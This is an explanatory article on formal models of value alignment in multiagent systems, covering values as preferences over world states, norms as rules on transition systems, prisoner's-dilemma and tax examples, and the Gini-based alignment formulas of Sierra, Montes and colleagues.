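# Value alignment in multiagent systems: values as preferences over world states, and norms aligned to them

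## What do values, norms and alignment mean in a multiagent system?

Value alignment is the problem of making artificial agents act in keeping with human values. In a multiagent system, many agents, perhaps including people, interact in a shared environment, so the problem covers what they bring about together as well as what each does alone. One line of research, based largely at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona, treats this version of the problem formally. It defines a value, such as equality or security, as a standard by which an agent judges states of the world better or worse. A norm is a rule that a designer or an authority imposes on the agents, and it is aligned with a value when it leads the system towards states that are better by that standard.

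Sierra, Osman and colleagues set out the idea in *Value alignment* (2021). They presented the work in Montreal on 14 May at RAIA 2019, a workshop on responsible artificial intelligence agents, but did not post it on the preprint server arXiv until October 2021.

Elsewhere the phrase "value alignment" has no settled meaning. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found broad agreement on the aim, but definitions that were varied, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some researchers use the phrase to mean that a machine's objective function should match a person's. The reviewers remarked that one definition, based on preferences between norms, seemed far removed from all the others. The Barcelona work is close to that definition, since it too concerns whether a system's rules are aligned.

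### Why align the rules of a platform?

The online marketplace eBay is a recent example of such a setting. Maruccia's *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots* reported that from 20 February 2026 eBay's user agreement would ban bots that place orders without human intervention and require any AI agent to have eBay's prior permission to operate there. Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, could still browse the site for some months after that. One user had it compile a daily digest of watches for sale, with prices, shipping details and notes on condition, until it could no longer retrieve anything in November. According to The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026), eBay did not explain why Muse had lost access and denied imposing a blanket ban. Amazon shuts out all outside agents, while Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to agents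 that buy for a shopper. Such agents still account for very few orders. The delivery company DoorDash has received several hundred orders through them, compared with 993 million total orders in the latest quarter, according to Infobae's *Muse, el asistente de compras con IA de Meta, dejó de poder* (2026).

eBay did not build Muse and cannot rewrite its reasoning. What eBay does control is the site: who may enter, which actions the software accepts and what follows from them.

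Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, argue from this position and treat alignment as a property that norms have with respect to values. The obvious alternative is to write values into each agent's reasoning, so that the agent uses them to choose its plans. They grant that this makes an agent's choices easy to explain, but they reject it because it requires a lot of hand-coded information and complete access to the agent's inner workings, which the host of an open platform doesn't have.

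Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, in *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*, describe the kind of platform this research is about. An agent is any entity, human or software, that can act in the shared space and has its own decision model, which the system cannot access. Agents may serve different principals, may fail to follow the rules, and may come and go, so nobody knows in advance who will be present. One of their examples is uHelp, an app through which single-parent families share babysitting and school runs and lend each other strollers and blenders. The families value safety, among other things, and want only people with proper credentials to be able to collect a child. A rule requiring those credentials protects the child whatever the motives of the person who offers to help.

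Opaque agents are a problem for this approach too. A host that cannot see how agents decide cannot be sure how they will respond to a new rule, and therefore what the rule will achieve. Sierra and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by having the agents choose actions at random.

### States, joint actions and paths

Calculating whether a norm serves a value requires a precise description of the world and how it changes. A two-player game is enough to show this. Suppose two trading agents, α and β, meet repeatedly. In each round, each agent either cooperates, say by delivering what it promised, or defects by cheating. The table gives the points they earn, α's first.

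| | β cooperates | β defects |
|---|---|---|
| **α cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **α defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, or the iterated prisoner's dilemma when the agents play it repeatedly. Whatever β does, α earns 3 more points by defecting (9 instead of 6 if β cooperates, and 3 instead of 0 if β defects). The same is true for β. But if both defect, they get 3 each, whereas they would get 6 each if both cooperated.

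Montes and Sierra (2020) define the game formally in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*. A state is the pair of totals the agents have accumulated so far, and play starts at (0, 0). A joint action is the pair of choices the agents make in one round. Each agent has two options, so there are four joint actions. If both cooperate in the first round, the state changes from (0, 0) to (6, 6). This change is called a transition.

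A labelled transition system combines these in a triple (S, A, T), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and T the set of transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the resulting state, so T ⊆ S × A × S. One can draw the system as dots joined by arrows, each labelled with an action. In the game, four arrows lead out of every dot.

A path is a sequence of transitions, each starting where the last one ended. Suppose that after a round of cooperation α defects while β cooperates, and that both defect in the round after that:

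(0, 0) → (6, 6) → (15, 6) → (18, 9)

This path has three transitions, and its outcome is its last state, (18, 9). Ten rounds allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different paths. Larger systems have too many paths to list, so researchers usually draw a random sample.

What the designer records in a state affects which behaviours can be told apart. If α cheats a cooperating β in one round and β does the same to α in the next, each ends with 9 points. They also end with 9 points each if they both cooperate once and then both defect once. The final state is (9, 9) either way, so it does not show whether the agents exploited each other. A designer who cares about exploitation would have to add it to the state, for instance as a count of how often each agent has defected against a cooperating partner.

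### What counts as a norm

Montes and Sierra use "norm" only to mean a prescription, which is an obligation, prohibition or permission that an authority lays down. In ordinary speech a norm can also be a habit that nobody decreed. Researchers on multiagent systems call this a convention, meaning a pattern of behaviour that spreads through a population until it dominates, without any central authority. If α and β drifted into regular cooperation, they would have a convention, but if the platform's operator ordered them to cooperate, they would be under a prescription. A strategy is an agent's own way of choosing its next action from the history of play, such as copying its partner's last move, whereas the designer sets the norms and the agents cannot control them.

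A host can regiment a norm, which means making the forbidden action unavailable. A regimented ban on defection would delete three of the four arrows at every state of the game, leaving only the one that adds 6 points to each total. A host can also enforce a norm by leaving the action available, watching for violations and punishing them. eBay seems to use both methods. Its robots.txt file, a set of instructions for visiting bots, cannot fully keep them out, as Maruccia points out, so the ban in the user agreement relies on the threat of legal consequences. A technical block like the one Muse apparently ran into makes the action unavailable.

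In the game, defection always earns 3 points more than cooperation. If the platform detects a defection with probability q and fines the agent F points, an agent that maximises its expected points will stop defecting once q × F is greater than 3. If the platform catches half of all defections, the fine must exceed 6. With certain detection but a fine of only 2, an agent that defects against a cooperator still keeps 7 points, one more than it would have earned by cooperating. Montes and Sierra describe regimentation as the extreme case of a sanctioned norm, with detection certain, but certain detection amounts to regimentation only if the penalty also outweighs the gain or the platform reverses the act. Even a heavy fine may not stop an agent that cares about something other than points.

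Many norms change what an action brings about without forbidding anything. Sierra and colleagues give the example of income tax. Without tax, payday raises a worker's money from x to x + salary; under a 20 per cent tax, the same event raises it to x + 0.8 × salary. They call the transition system produced by applying norms a normative world, and they allow it to contain new states and transitions. Montes and Sierra (2020, 2022) describe it more narrowly, as a subset of the original transitions. This description fits a ban, which only removes transitions, but not a tax on the prisoner's dilemma. If the platform takes a third of all winnings, a first round of cooperation leads to (4, 4), which no untaxed game can reach because all untaxed totals are multiples of 3. The narrower description works for a tax only if the unregulated world already contains every transfer the tax could cause, as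 in the 2022 paper's tax model, where unregulated agents can exchange money freely.

### The four assumptions

Sierra and colleagues build on four assumptions, the first of which, about what values are, comes from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs tied to feelings. They refer to desirable goals and apply across specific actions and situations, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events. People also rank their values, and the ranking guides what they do when values compete. Schwartz identifies ten broad values, including security, tradition, power, self-direction and universalism. He thinks they are likely to be universal because they help people cope with their biological needs, the demands of coordinated social life, and the survival and welfare needs of groups.

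The formal model uses only part of Schwartz's account of values. It keeps the ideas that values serve as standards, refer to desirable goals and reach beyond specific actions. It leaves out feeling, which is reasonable for software, and the circle in which Schwartz arranges the ten values by how far the pursuit of one conflicts with another. Equality and personal gain, the values examined in the prisoner's dilemma studies, are not among the ten by name. The model therefore adopts a conception of what a value is, but any cross-cultural evidence for the ten values does not support a particular formula for equality.

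A value applies across many situations, so someone has to specify what it means in each one. Montes and Sierra call this step grounding. Equality may mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and splitting chores evenly at home. In the game, it might mean keeping the two totals close together. Moving from (6, 6) to (15, 6) would then reduce equality while increasing α's personal gain. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) observe in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* that norms apply to a whole society while values belong to each agent, so α and β may judge the same rule differently.

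The second assumption is consequentialist, in that the worth of a value lies in the outcomes of the actions that accord with it. This permits the comparison just made, of whether the state before an action or the state after it is better. Sierra and colleagues concede that the assumption eventually commits them to commensurable values, which one can weigh against each other on a common scale. Anyone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results will resist the consequentialist assumption.

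Under the third assumption, norms exist to promote desired behaviour and discourage undesired behaviour. They do this by attaching rewards and penalties to what agents do. A norm should therefore be judged by its results, not by its wording or the intentions behind it. For example, a tax meant to increase equality is misaligned with equality if wealth ends up more unequal.

The last assumption is that agents interact in a regulated online space, which they may enter and leave. At any moment the space has one explicit state, identical for every agent, and only events that the system admits and actions that comply with its rules can change that state. This is easy to assume in the prisoner's dilemma, where a public ledger could record the totals, but it is a strong condition elsewhere. Taken literally, it rules out violations, because an action that breaks the rules would have no effect. A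 designer who wants to study tax evaders therefore has to build evasion into the system as a possible move, with its own chance of detection and fine.

The assumption also requires a clear boundary around the system, and agents can cross it. The Paypers reported that when Muse could no longer read eBay's pages, it sometimes sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. eBay's rules do not govern those sites, and a model whose states record only what happens on eBay would leave out whatever users did on them.

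## How can a value be written as a preference between states?

Sierra and colleagues put a number on judgements such as the earlier one, that moving from (6, 6) to (15, 6) reduces equality. They define a value-based preference, Prf, as a function

Prf: S × S × G × V → [−1, 1]

where S is the set of states, G the set of agents and V the set of values. The function takes two states, an agent and a value, and returns a number from −1 to 1. Once the agent and the value are fixed, Prf(s, s′) is how much that agent prefers s′ to s in the light of that value.

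A positive number means the agent prefers s′, a negative number means it prefers s, and 0 means it likes them equally. The further the number is from 0, the stronger the preference. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) reuses the definition but reverses the signs, so a positive number means the agent prefers the first state, s. The same preference can therefore appear as −0.6 in one paper and +0.6 in the other.

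The function needs to know which agent is judging because people who share a value may understand it differently. One supporter of equality may accept a loss to bring it about, while another supports it only as long as it costs nothing. Even two agents with the same attitude can disagree about a particular change if the attitude refers to "my own gain", since α's gain is not β's. (How to combine several agents' preferences, or one agent's preferences over several values, is a separate problem.)

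What makes one state better than another is that it has different properties, and only some of those bear on a given value. Sierra and colleagues use equality between men and women as an example. Whether women and men earn the same salary is relevant, and so is whether maternity and paternity leave are equal. Whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 is irrelevant. They write the dependence as

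Prf(s, s′) = f(P(s ⊨ Φ), P(s′ ⊨ Φ))

where Φ is the set of properties relevant to the value, and P(s ⊨ Φ) is the probability, or the degree, to which state s satisfies them. They leave both P and f undefined, for future work.

The preference depends heavily on how P and f are defined. Suppose that Φ contains equal pay and equal leave, that a country has neither, and that a reform introduces equal leave only. If P is the probability that a state has both properties, it stays at 0. If P is the degree to which a state has them, measured as the share that hold, it rises from 0 to 0.5. The simplest choice for f is to subtract P in the first state from P in the second, which always gives a result between −1 and 1. The reform then scores 0 if P is a probability and 0.5 if it is a degree, although Sierra and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms.

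### From labels on transitions to numbers

The idea comes from research on practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) explains that someone may accept every fact in an argument for an action and still reject the action because it does not support her values. Programs that argue about actions therefore need to represent values.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *States, goals and values*, start from a standard pattern of argument in which an agent should perform an action in the present circumstances because it will bring about new circumstances that achieve a goal and promote a value. For example, a thirsty person in a bar should order a pint of lager because it will quench their thirst and so increase their happiness. In their earlier formal version, a function δ labels each transition between two states with +, − or =, according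 to whether it promotes a value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged.

Prf is recognisably derived from δ, but it gives a number instead of a sign. Both apply to a change of state. Atkinson and Bench-Capon defend the use of changes by pointing out that reaching a state in which you have $100 promotes wealth only if you had less than $100 before.

The label that δ gives can also depend on the action itself, if the action has intrinsic value, but Prf takes only the two states as input, so it cannot reflect any fraud that the state does not record. Atkinson and Bench-Capon were also dissatisfied with bare labels, because agents who disagreed about a label had no reasons to cite. They replaced δ with explicit rules connecting goals to values, which each agent can accept or reject individually. In the 2019 model, the state properties would be the natural place for such reasons, but Sierra and colleagues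 left them undefined.

The other source of this idea is a group in Utrecht. Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2010), in *Practical Reasoning Using Values*, pointed out that people give the same value different meanings, and defined values as preference orders so that agents could argue about those meanings. Their related paper, *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, calls such an order a perspective and applies it to buying a house. Agent α finds a central neighbourhood fun, whereas agent β finds it fun to live near nature. The same attribute can also support opposite orders. In their example, downtown is the most sociable neighbourhood, ahead of the village and the suburb, but the least quiet.

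A perspective must be transitive, so if the second house is at least as comfortable as the first, and the third at least as comfortable as the second, then the third is at least as comfortable as the first. A perspective may also leave two outcomes incomparable. Prf, by contrast, must return a number for every pair of states, so an agent cannot decline to compare two states, and its definition does not require the numbers to be transitive.

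### Four readings of equality

Sierra and colleagues give four formulas that agent α might use for "equality" in the prisoner's dilemma, to show how much the meaning of a value can vary. Let (x, y) be the totals of α and β before a round and (x′, y′) the totals after it.

- **Strict equality.** α prefers states in which the totals are closer together: |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)
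- **Conditional equality.** α prefers more equal states, but only if its own gain is not lower: (1 − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)) × (x′ − x) / max(x′, x)
- **Conditional gain.** α prefers states in which it has gained more, but only if equality is not lower: (x′ − x) / (2 max(x′, x)) − (y′ − y) / (2 max(y′, y))
- **Own gain.** α prefers states in which it has gained more, whatever happens to equality: (x′ − x) / max(x′, x)

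The descriptions after the names paraphrase those in the paper. The table shows the formulas' results for the four possible outcomes at (6, 6), and for a round in which β retaliates after α has cheated.

| Transition | Strict equality | Conditional equality | Conditional gain | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate: (6, 6) → (12, 12) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both defect: (6, 6) → (9, 9) | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
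| α cheats β: (6, 6) → (15, 6) | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| β cheats α: (6, 6) → (6, 15) | −0.60 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| β cheats back: (15, 6) → (15, 15) | 0.60 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |

Strict equality and own gain both behave as described. Strict equality is also the subtraction suggested earlier, with 1 − |x − y| / max(x, y) as the degree to which a state satisfies equality. Own gain is unrelated to equality and is included to mark the far end of the range.

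The formulas for the two in the middle, whose holders Sierra and colleagues call moderate supporters of equality, do not match their descriptions. Under conditional equality, for example, α should approve when β cheats back, because the totals become perfectly equal and α loses nothing, but the formula gives 0. It gives 0.24 when α cheats β, even though equality falls. The formula measures α's own gain, reduced according to how unequal the new state is.

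Conditional gain is further from its description. It gives α a score of 0.30 for cheating when the two agents are perfectly equal, which the description seems to rule out. The formula is positive whenever α's total grows by a larger proportion than β's, so it ranks states by the ratio of x to y, and the best state is the one in which α is furthest ahead. It favours a narrower gap only while α is behind, which is closer to rivalry than to moderate egalitarianism.

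I don't think this is a problem for the definition of Prf, which accepts any function with the right inputs and outputs. But it shows how easily a formula can fail to match the sentence meant to explain it, even with only two agents and two numbers.

The scores also depend on the size of the totals. Under own gain, earning 6 points scores 1 if α starts from 0, 0.5 if it starts from 6, and 0.1 if it starts from 54. At (0, 0), where play begins, the strict formula divides zero by zero, so a program needs a separate rule for the first round.

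### The Gini index

In 2020 Montes and Sierra replaced these formulas with others that depend less on the particular rewards in the game. For equality they used the Gini index, a standard measure of how unequally a group shares its income or wealth. To calculate it, take the difference in wealth between every agent and every agent (including itself), ignore the signs, and add the differences up. Then divide by twice the average wealth times the square of the number of agents:

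GI = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where n is the number of agents and x̄ their average wealth. If everyone has the same amount, every difference is 0 and so is the index.

With two agents the formula reduces to |x − y| / (2(x + y)). At (15, 6) this is 9/42, or about 0.21. If one agent has everything, the index is 1/2, which is the highest it can go with two agents. Montes and Sierra wanted perfect equality to score +1 and complete inequality −1, so they stretched the interval from 0 to 1/2 over the interval from −1 to 1:

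Prf(s, s′) = 1 − 4 × GI(s′) = 1 − 2|x′ − y′| / (x′ + y′)

The result is the same for α and β, since swapping their totals doesn't change it. At (15, 6) it is 1 − 18/21, or about 0.14, so a state in which α has two and a half times as much as β still counts slightly in favour of equality. The score reaches 0 only when one agent has three times as much as the other. That ratio follows from where the middle of the interval falls, not from an argument that three to one is morally neutral.

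The right conversion depends on the number of agents, n, because the highest possible index is (n − 1)/n. In 2022 Montes and Sierra studied a society of 200 agents, where one agent owning everything gives an index of 0.995. They could therefore use 1 − 2 × GI, whose lowest value in that society is −0.99. In the two-agent game, the same conversion would never go below 0, even if α took every point.

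### What the definition does not require

Philosophers usually regard a few conditions as part of what "prefer" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences includes the conditions that if you prefer A to B, you do not also prefer B to A, and that you are indifferent between A and itself. The definition of Prf requires neither, and the 2020 equality formula violates both. The formula gives +1 for going from (6, 6) to (9, 9) and would give +1 for going back, so each state counts as better than the other. It would also give +1 for staying at (6, 6), so that state counts as better than itself.

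The cause is that s does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula. Only the second state counts. The effect is clearest along the three-round path from the previous section. (For the strict formula, the table sets 0/0 to 0 in the opening round.)

| Transition | Strict equality, 2019 | Gini formula, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (6, 6) | 0 | 1 |
| (6, 6) → (15, 6) | −0.60 | 0.14 |
| (15, 6) → (18, 9) | 0.10 | 0.33 |

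α exploits β in the second round, and the two formulas give that round scores with different signs. In ten rounds of mutual cooperation, each round would score +1 under the Gini formula and 0 under the strict one.

Montes and Sierra ignored the first state deliberately. They say that a preference function could instead use the rise or fall of the Gini index, but because the game starts from perfect equality, they thought it more helpful to watch for disparity as it arises than to compare each state with the one before. That is a fair point, since no later state can be more equal than the first. A formula based on change could therefore never give a positive total, and a norm that preserved equality perfectly would earn 0. But a positive number from their formula shows only that the new state is fairly equal, whereas the definition says it means that the new state is preferable to the old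 one.

The formula for personal gain has a similar problem. It gives −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1 to an agent that earns 0, 3, 6 or 9 points in a round. Taken literally, the −1/3 means that an agent that has just earned 3 points would rather not have them. The numbers make sense as a ranking of the four possible rewards, with zero halfway between the middle two.

The definition also doesn't require someone to prefer s′ to s by exactly as much as they disprefer s to s′. Under conditional equality, going from (6, 6) to (15, 6) scores 0.24, while the reverse move would score −0.60. This asymmetry is easier to defend, because many people mind losing an amount of money more than they enjoy winning it, and a theory of values might reasonably allow for that.

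Cycles are harder to defend, but a method that looks reasonable can produce them. Suppose the families on uHelp compare three babysitters for safety by marking each one on credentials, experience and how close they live, with 3 as the best mark.

| | Credentials | Experience | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Clara** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The score for moving from one babysitter to another is found by counting the properties on which the second is better, subtracting the number on which the second is worse, and dividing the result by three. Ben beats Anna on experience and closeness, so moving from Anna to Ben scores 1/3. Moving from Ben to Clara also scores 1/3, because Clara beats Ben on credentials and closeness. Moving from Clara back to Anna, the family's starting point, scores 1/3 as well, because Anna beats Clara on credentials and experience.

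Prf can take all of these values. Sierra and colleagues judge a norm by averaging the preferences over the transitions it allows, so a rule that made families rotate through the three babysitters forever would appear to keep improving safety. The perspectives of van der Weide and colleagues exclude such a cycle because they are transitive. Summarising all the properties of each state in a single degree, and then subtracting one state's degree from the other's, would also exclude it.

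### Scoring one state at a time

In 2022 Montes and Sierra dropped the comparison of pairs. For each value v they define a semantics function

f_v: S → [−1, 1]

which scores a single state. A score near −1 means that the state strongly opposes the value, near 0 that it is neutral, and near +1 that it strongly promotes it. They chose a bounded range because they wanted to compare values with each other, and with unbounded scores it would be hard to tell which value a set of norms was really pursuing. The choice of 1 as the bound is only for convenience.

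For equality, the semantics function is 1 − 2 × GI, as above. Montes and Sierra use a second value, fairness, in a model where 10 of the 200 agents try to evade a tax. They take fairness to mean that evaders should end up poor. The model sorts the agents by wealth into five groups of 40, and the score is twice the proportion of evaders who are in the poorest group, minus 1. The score is +1 if all ten are in that group, and would be around −0.6 if evaders were no more likely than anyone else to be poor, since about two of them would be in it. Montes and Sierra note that the function would need adjusting if there were more evaders than places in the poorest group. With 50 evaders, for example, only 40 could fit, so the score could not exceed 0.6.

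This definition of fairness is quite narrow, since it leaves out how the other 190 agents fare. But readers can at least inspect it, and it shows that grounding a value this way includes deciding which amounts of a feature count as bad, neutral and good.

Giving each state its own score makes the rankings consistent. If Clara scores higher than Ben and Ben higher than Anna, then Clara must score higher than Anna. No state can be better than itself, and two states cannot each be better than the other. To get a preference between two states, a designer can subtract one score from the other and halve the result to keep it between −1 and 1.

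The opposite conversion, from preferences between states to scores for single states, is not always possible. Under the own-gain formula from 2019, α scores 0.5 for going from 3 points to 6 and another 0.5 for going from 6 to 12, but only 0.75 for going from 3 to 12 in one round. The formula ranks the states consistently, but subtracting scores for single states cannot reproduce these numbers, because going from 3 to 12 would then have to score 1, the sum of the two smaller steps.

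The new version no longer accounts for where the agents started. They can reach (15, 6) in at least two ways. From (6, 6), α cheats β, which makes the totals much less equal. From (12, 3), both agents defect, which makes the totals proportionally more equal. A semantics function gives (15, 6) the same score in both cases. Atkinson and Bench-Capon had this situation in mind with their $100 example. The designer can recover part of the information by subtracting the earlier state's score. If the value concerns the change itself, as when people resent losing something they already had, subtraction won't help unless the designer adds the relevant history to the state.

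The function f_v also does not depend on the agent. In the 2019 formulation, α and β could each have their own version of equality, but f_v is the same for the whole system. Montes and Sierra say that they give the designer complete control over what a value means. This suits a platform whose owner has to choose one set of rules. But users who reject the owner's idea of equality can express their disagreement in the model only by treating their own idea as a different value.

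More recent work tries to keep preferences consistent while still taking history into account. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) defines alignment with a value as a weak order, which is a ranking that makes every pair comparable and allows ties but not cycles. An alignment function then assigns numbers that agree with the ranking. The ranked items can be trajectories instead of states, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is mainly about learning such rankings from data. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and the actions taken in them. A ranking of trajectories can put the route through (12, 3) above or below the route through (6, 6), even though both end at (15, 6). It can also take account of how an agent acted, which δ allowed and Prf did not.

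## How is a norm's alignment with a value calculated?

Once a value has a formula, a norm's alignment with it is calculated by finding the changes the norm leads to and combining their scores. According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, researchers often use a function to measure how far a norm promotes or demotes a value, but they usually overlook the mathematics behind it, and the 2019 model is an exception. Sierra and colleagues calculate the function's output from the states that agents can reach while the norm is in force.

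### The normative world

Sierra and colleagues treat a norm as a logical formula that gives the conditions under which an agent may perform an action, together with the results of performing it. Their 20 per cent income tax leaves the conditions alone and reduces what payday adds to a worker's money. Applying norms throughout the original world (S, A, T) produces the normative world

(S_N, A, N, T_N)

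where N is the set of norms, and S_N and T_N are the states and transitions that exist once the norms apply. The set of actions, A, stays the same.

Here the taxed payday may lead to a state that is not in S. Under Montes and Sierra's definition, norms can only remove transitions, so the designer has to include the taxed payday in the original world. The difference between the definitions then no longer matters, because the calculation uses only the paths that the norm allows.

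### Averaging over transitions

Sierra and colleagues define the degree of alignment of a norm with a value, for a given agent, as the average preference over all the transitions of all the paths in the normative world:

Algn = Σₚ Σ_d Prf(p_I[d], p_F[d]) / Σₚ |p|

Here p ranges over the paths, |p| is the number of transitions in a path, and p_I[d] and p_F[d] are the states before and after its d-th transition. The formula divides the sum of the preferences by the total number of transitions, giving a result between −1 and 1. The norm is aligned with the value if the result is positive and misaligned if it is negative.

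For example, a single round of the prisoner's dilemma starting from (6, 6) has four possible transitions when there is no norm. Under the strict equality formula, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each score 0, and the two transitions in which only one agent defects each score −0.60, so the average is −0.30. If the platform regiments a ban on defection, only mutual cooperation is possible, and the score is 0.

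The difference between two such scores is the relative alignment of the norms:

RAlgn(n₁/n₂) = Algn(n₁) − Algn(n₂)

A positive result means that n₁ is better aligned with the value than n₂. Compared with having no norm, the ban has a relative alignment of 0 − (−0.30) = 0.30. A regimented order to defect would have the same relative alignment, since mutual defection also keeps the totals equal. The two norms are therefore equally aligned with strict equality, although the agents earn twice as much under the ban.

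The own-gain formula does give them different scores. For α, the four transitions score 0.50 (both cooperate), 0.33 (both defect), 0.60 (α cheats) and 0 (β cheats), which average 0.36. The ban scores 0.50 and the order to defect scores 0.33. An agent that cares only about its own points would therefore welcome a ban on cheating if both agents otherwise act at random.

For longer games, Sierra and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates an average from randomly drawn cases. A program draws x paths, each with l transitions, and divides the sum of their preferences by x × l. The 2019 experiment used 20,000 paths of ten rounds. Montes and Sierra used 10,000 paths of the same length in 2020 and 500 in 2022.

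The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, x, so halving it takes four times as many paths. Because every path's score lies between −1 and 1, the standard error (roughly, the typical size of the random error) is at most 1/√x, which is 0.007 for 20,000 paths and 0.045 for 500. The standard error is usually much smaller than this limit, since few norms produce only paths that score −1 or 1.

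Sampling is less reliable when a value concerns rare disasters. If a stranger collects a child on one path in 10,000, a sample of 500 paths will include no such path about 95 per cent of the time.

### Scoring only the final state

In 2022 Montes and Sierra replaced the average over transitions with the expected score of the final state:

Algn = E[f_v(out(P^N))]

P^N is a path drawn at random from those that the normative system N allows, and "out" returns the last state of that path. The semantics function f_v scores this state, and E is the average score over paths, weighted by their probability. The formula scores a whole normative system, with all its parameters fixed, because several norms usually determine a transition together. In the tax model, for instance, an agent's wealth after one transition depends on both the tax rate and how the fund is shared out.

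Montes and Sierra look only at the final state because they judge norms by their ultimate consequences. They acknowledge that one could instead score every state along the path and combine the scores, perhaps by taking the average or minimum.

The designer determines which state is final by choosing when to stop the simulation. Montes and Sierra stop the tax model after ten transitions for computational convenience. A normative system that looks well aligned at that point might look poorly aligned after twenty transitions.

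### When do the two formulas agree?

The formulas are more closely related than they appear. Suppose the preference between two states is simply the difference in how good they are, so that Prf(s, s′) = u(s′) − u(s). Each intermediate state on a path then appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels out:

[u(s₁) − u(s₀)] + [u(s₂) − u(s₁)] + … + [u(s_l) − u(s_{l−1})] = u(s_l) − u(s₀)

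For strict equality, u is 1 minus the gap between the agents, where the gap is |x − y| / max(x, y). On the path (0, 0) → (6, 6) → (15, 6) → (18, 9), the three transitions score 0, −0.60 and 0.10. These add up to −0.50 because the gap grows from 0 at the start to 9/18, or 0.50, at the end.

If every path starts in s₀ and has l transitions, the 2019 formula therefore reduces to

(E[u(s_l)] − u(s₀)) / l

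The start and the length are the same for every norm, so a norm with a better expected final state also has a higher average, and both formulas rank the norms in the same order.

The two formulas can give the same norm very different scores. Suppose the initial state scores 0, and after ten rounds one norm leads to an average score of 0.8 and another to 0.2. Under the 2022 formula, their degrees of alignment are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the 2019 formula, they are 0.08 and 0.02, and would shrink further if the game went on longer without further improvement. A norm that scores 0.08 in one paper may therefore be better aligned than a norm that scores 0.2 in another.

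Ranking norms by final state and by average improvement per step can give different results if the paths have different lengths. Suppose one norm brings an improvement of 0.6 in three steps and another brings 0.8 in eight. The second leads to the better final state, but the first has the higher average, at 0.2 per step compared with 0.1.

They can also differ, even with equal lengths, when the preference function scores each state the agents visit instead of the change, as the 2020 Gini formula does. For example, ten weeks on uHelp, the babysitting app, could be scored for safety. Under one rule, the children are in danger for nine weeks, which score −1 each, and completely safe in the tenth, which scores +1. Under another, they are fairly safe throughout, and every week scores 0.5. The first rule has the better final state, 1 against 0.5, but a much lower average, (−9 + 1)/10 = −0.8 against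 0.5.

For safety, the average is a better guide than the final state, because a safe tenth week doesn't undo harm to a child in the third. The minimum might be better still if the families care most about the worst week. The final state makes more sense when the earlier states matter only as steps towards it, as in a savings scheme that aims for a certain balance by the end of the year.

### The 2019 tax experiment

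Sierra and colleagues tried their formula on three norms for the prisoner's dilemma: no tax, an incremental tax that takes 3 points from a win of 6 and 5 points from a win of 9, and a flat tax of one third. The table shows what an agent keeps under each norm.

| Points won in a round | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No tax** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| **Incremental tax** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Flat tax** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

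Nobody receives the revenue. The incremental tax also leaves the agents with 3 points each whether they both cooperate or both defect, so it removes the benefit of cooperating. This doesn't affect their behavior in the experiment, because they choose at random from the actions available to them. In most runs, one agent always takes the same action while the other chooses at random between cooperating and defecting. In the rest, both choose at random. Sierra and colleagues ranked the three norms for α under each of the four formulas for equality.

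The results for strict equality are easy to check by hand because only the final gap matters. Suppose the game starts at (0, 0), α always cooperates, and β cooperates in five of the ten rounds. Without tax, α earns 6 points in five rounds and nothing in the others, for a total of 30. β earns 6 points in five rounds and 9 in the other five, for a total of 75. The gap is 45/75, or 0.60. The same arithmetic gives the other entries.

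| | No tax | Incremental tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| **α always cooperates** | 45/75 = 0.60 | 20/35 = 0.57 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| **α always defects** | 45/60 = 0.75 | 20/35 = 0.57 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

The incremental tax leaves the smallest gap in both cases, and the other two norms tie. Sierra and colleagues report the same ranking, both here and when β is the agent that always takes the same action. The two intermediate formulas favoured the incremental tax only when β always defected, and otherwise gave a tie.

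In the first case, the incremental tax ranks first by a small margin. Dividing the gaps by ten rounds gives a degree of alignment of −0.060 without tax and −0.057 with the incremental tax, so the relative alignment is about 0.003. The paper prints only the rankings, which don't show the size of the margin.

The ranking does not depend on β cooperating exactly five times. Suppose α cheats β in j rounds, β cheats α in k rounds, both cooperate in c rounds and both defect in d rounds. Let m be the larger of j and k. The final gap is then

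- 9|j − k| / (9m + 6c + 3d) without tax
- 4|j − k| / (4m + 3c + 3d) under the incremental tax

Cross-multiplying shows that the second is never larger than the first. The incremental tax takes more than half of what a cheat wins and half of what cooperators win, so it always narrows the relative gap or leaves it unchanged.

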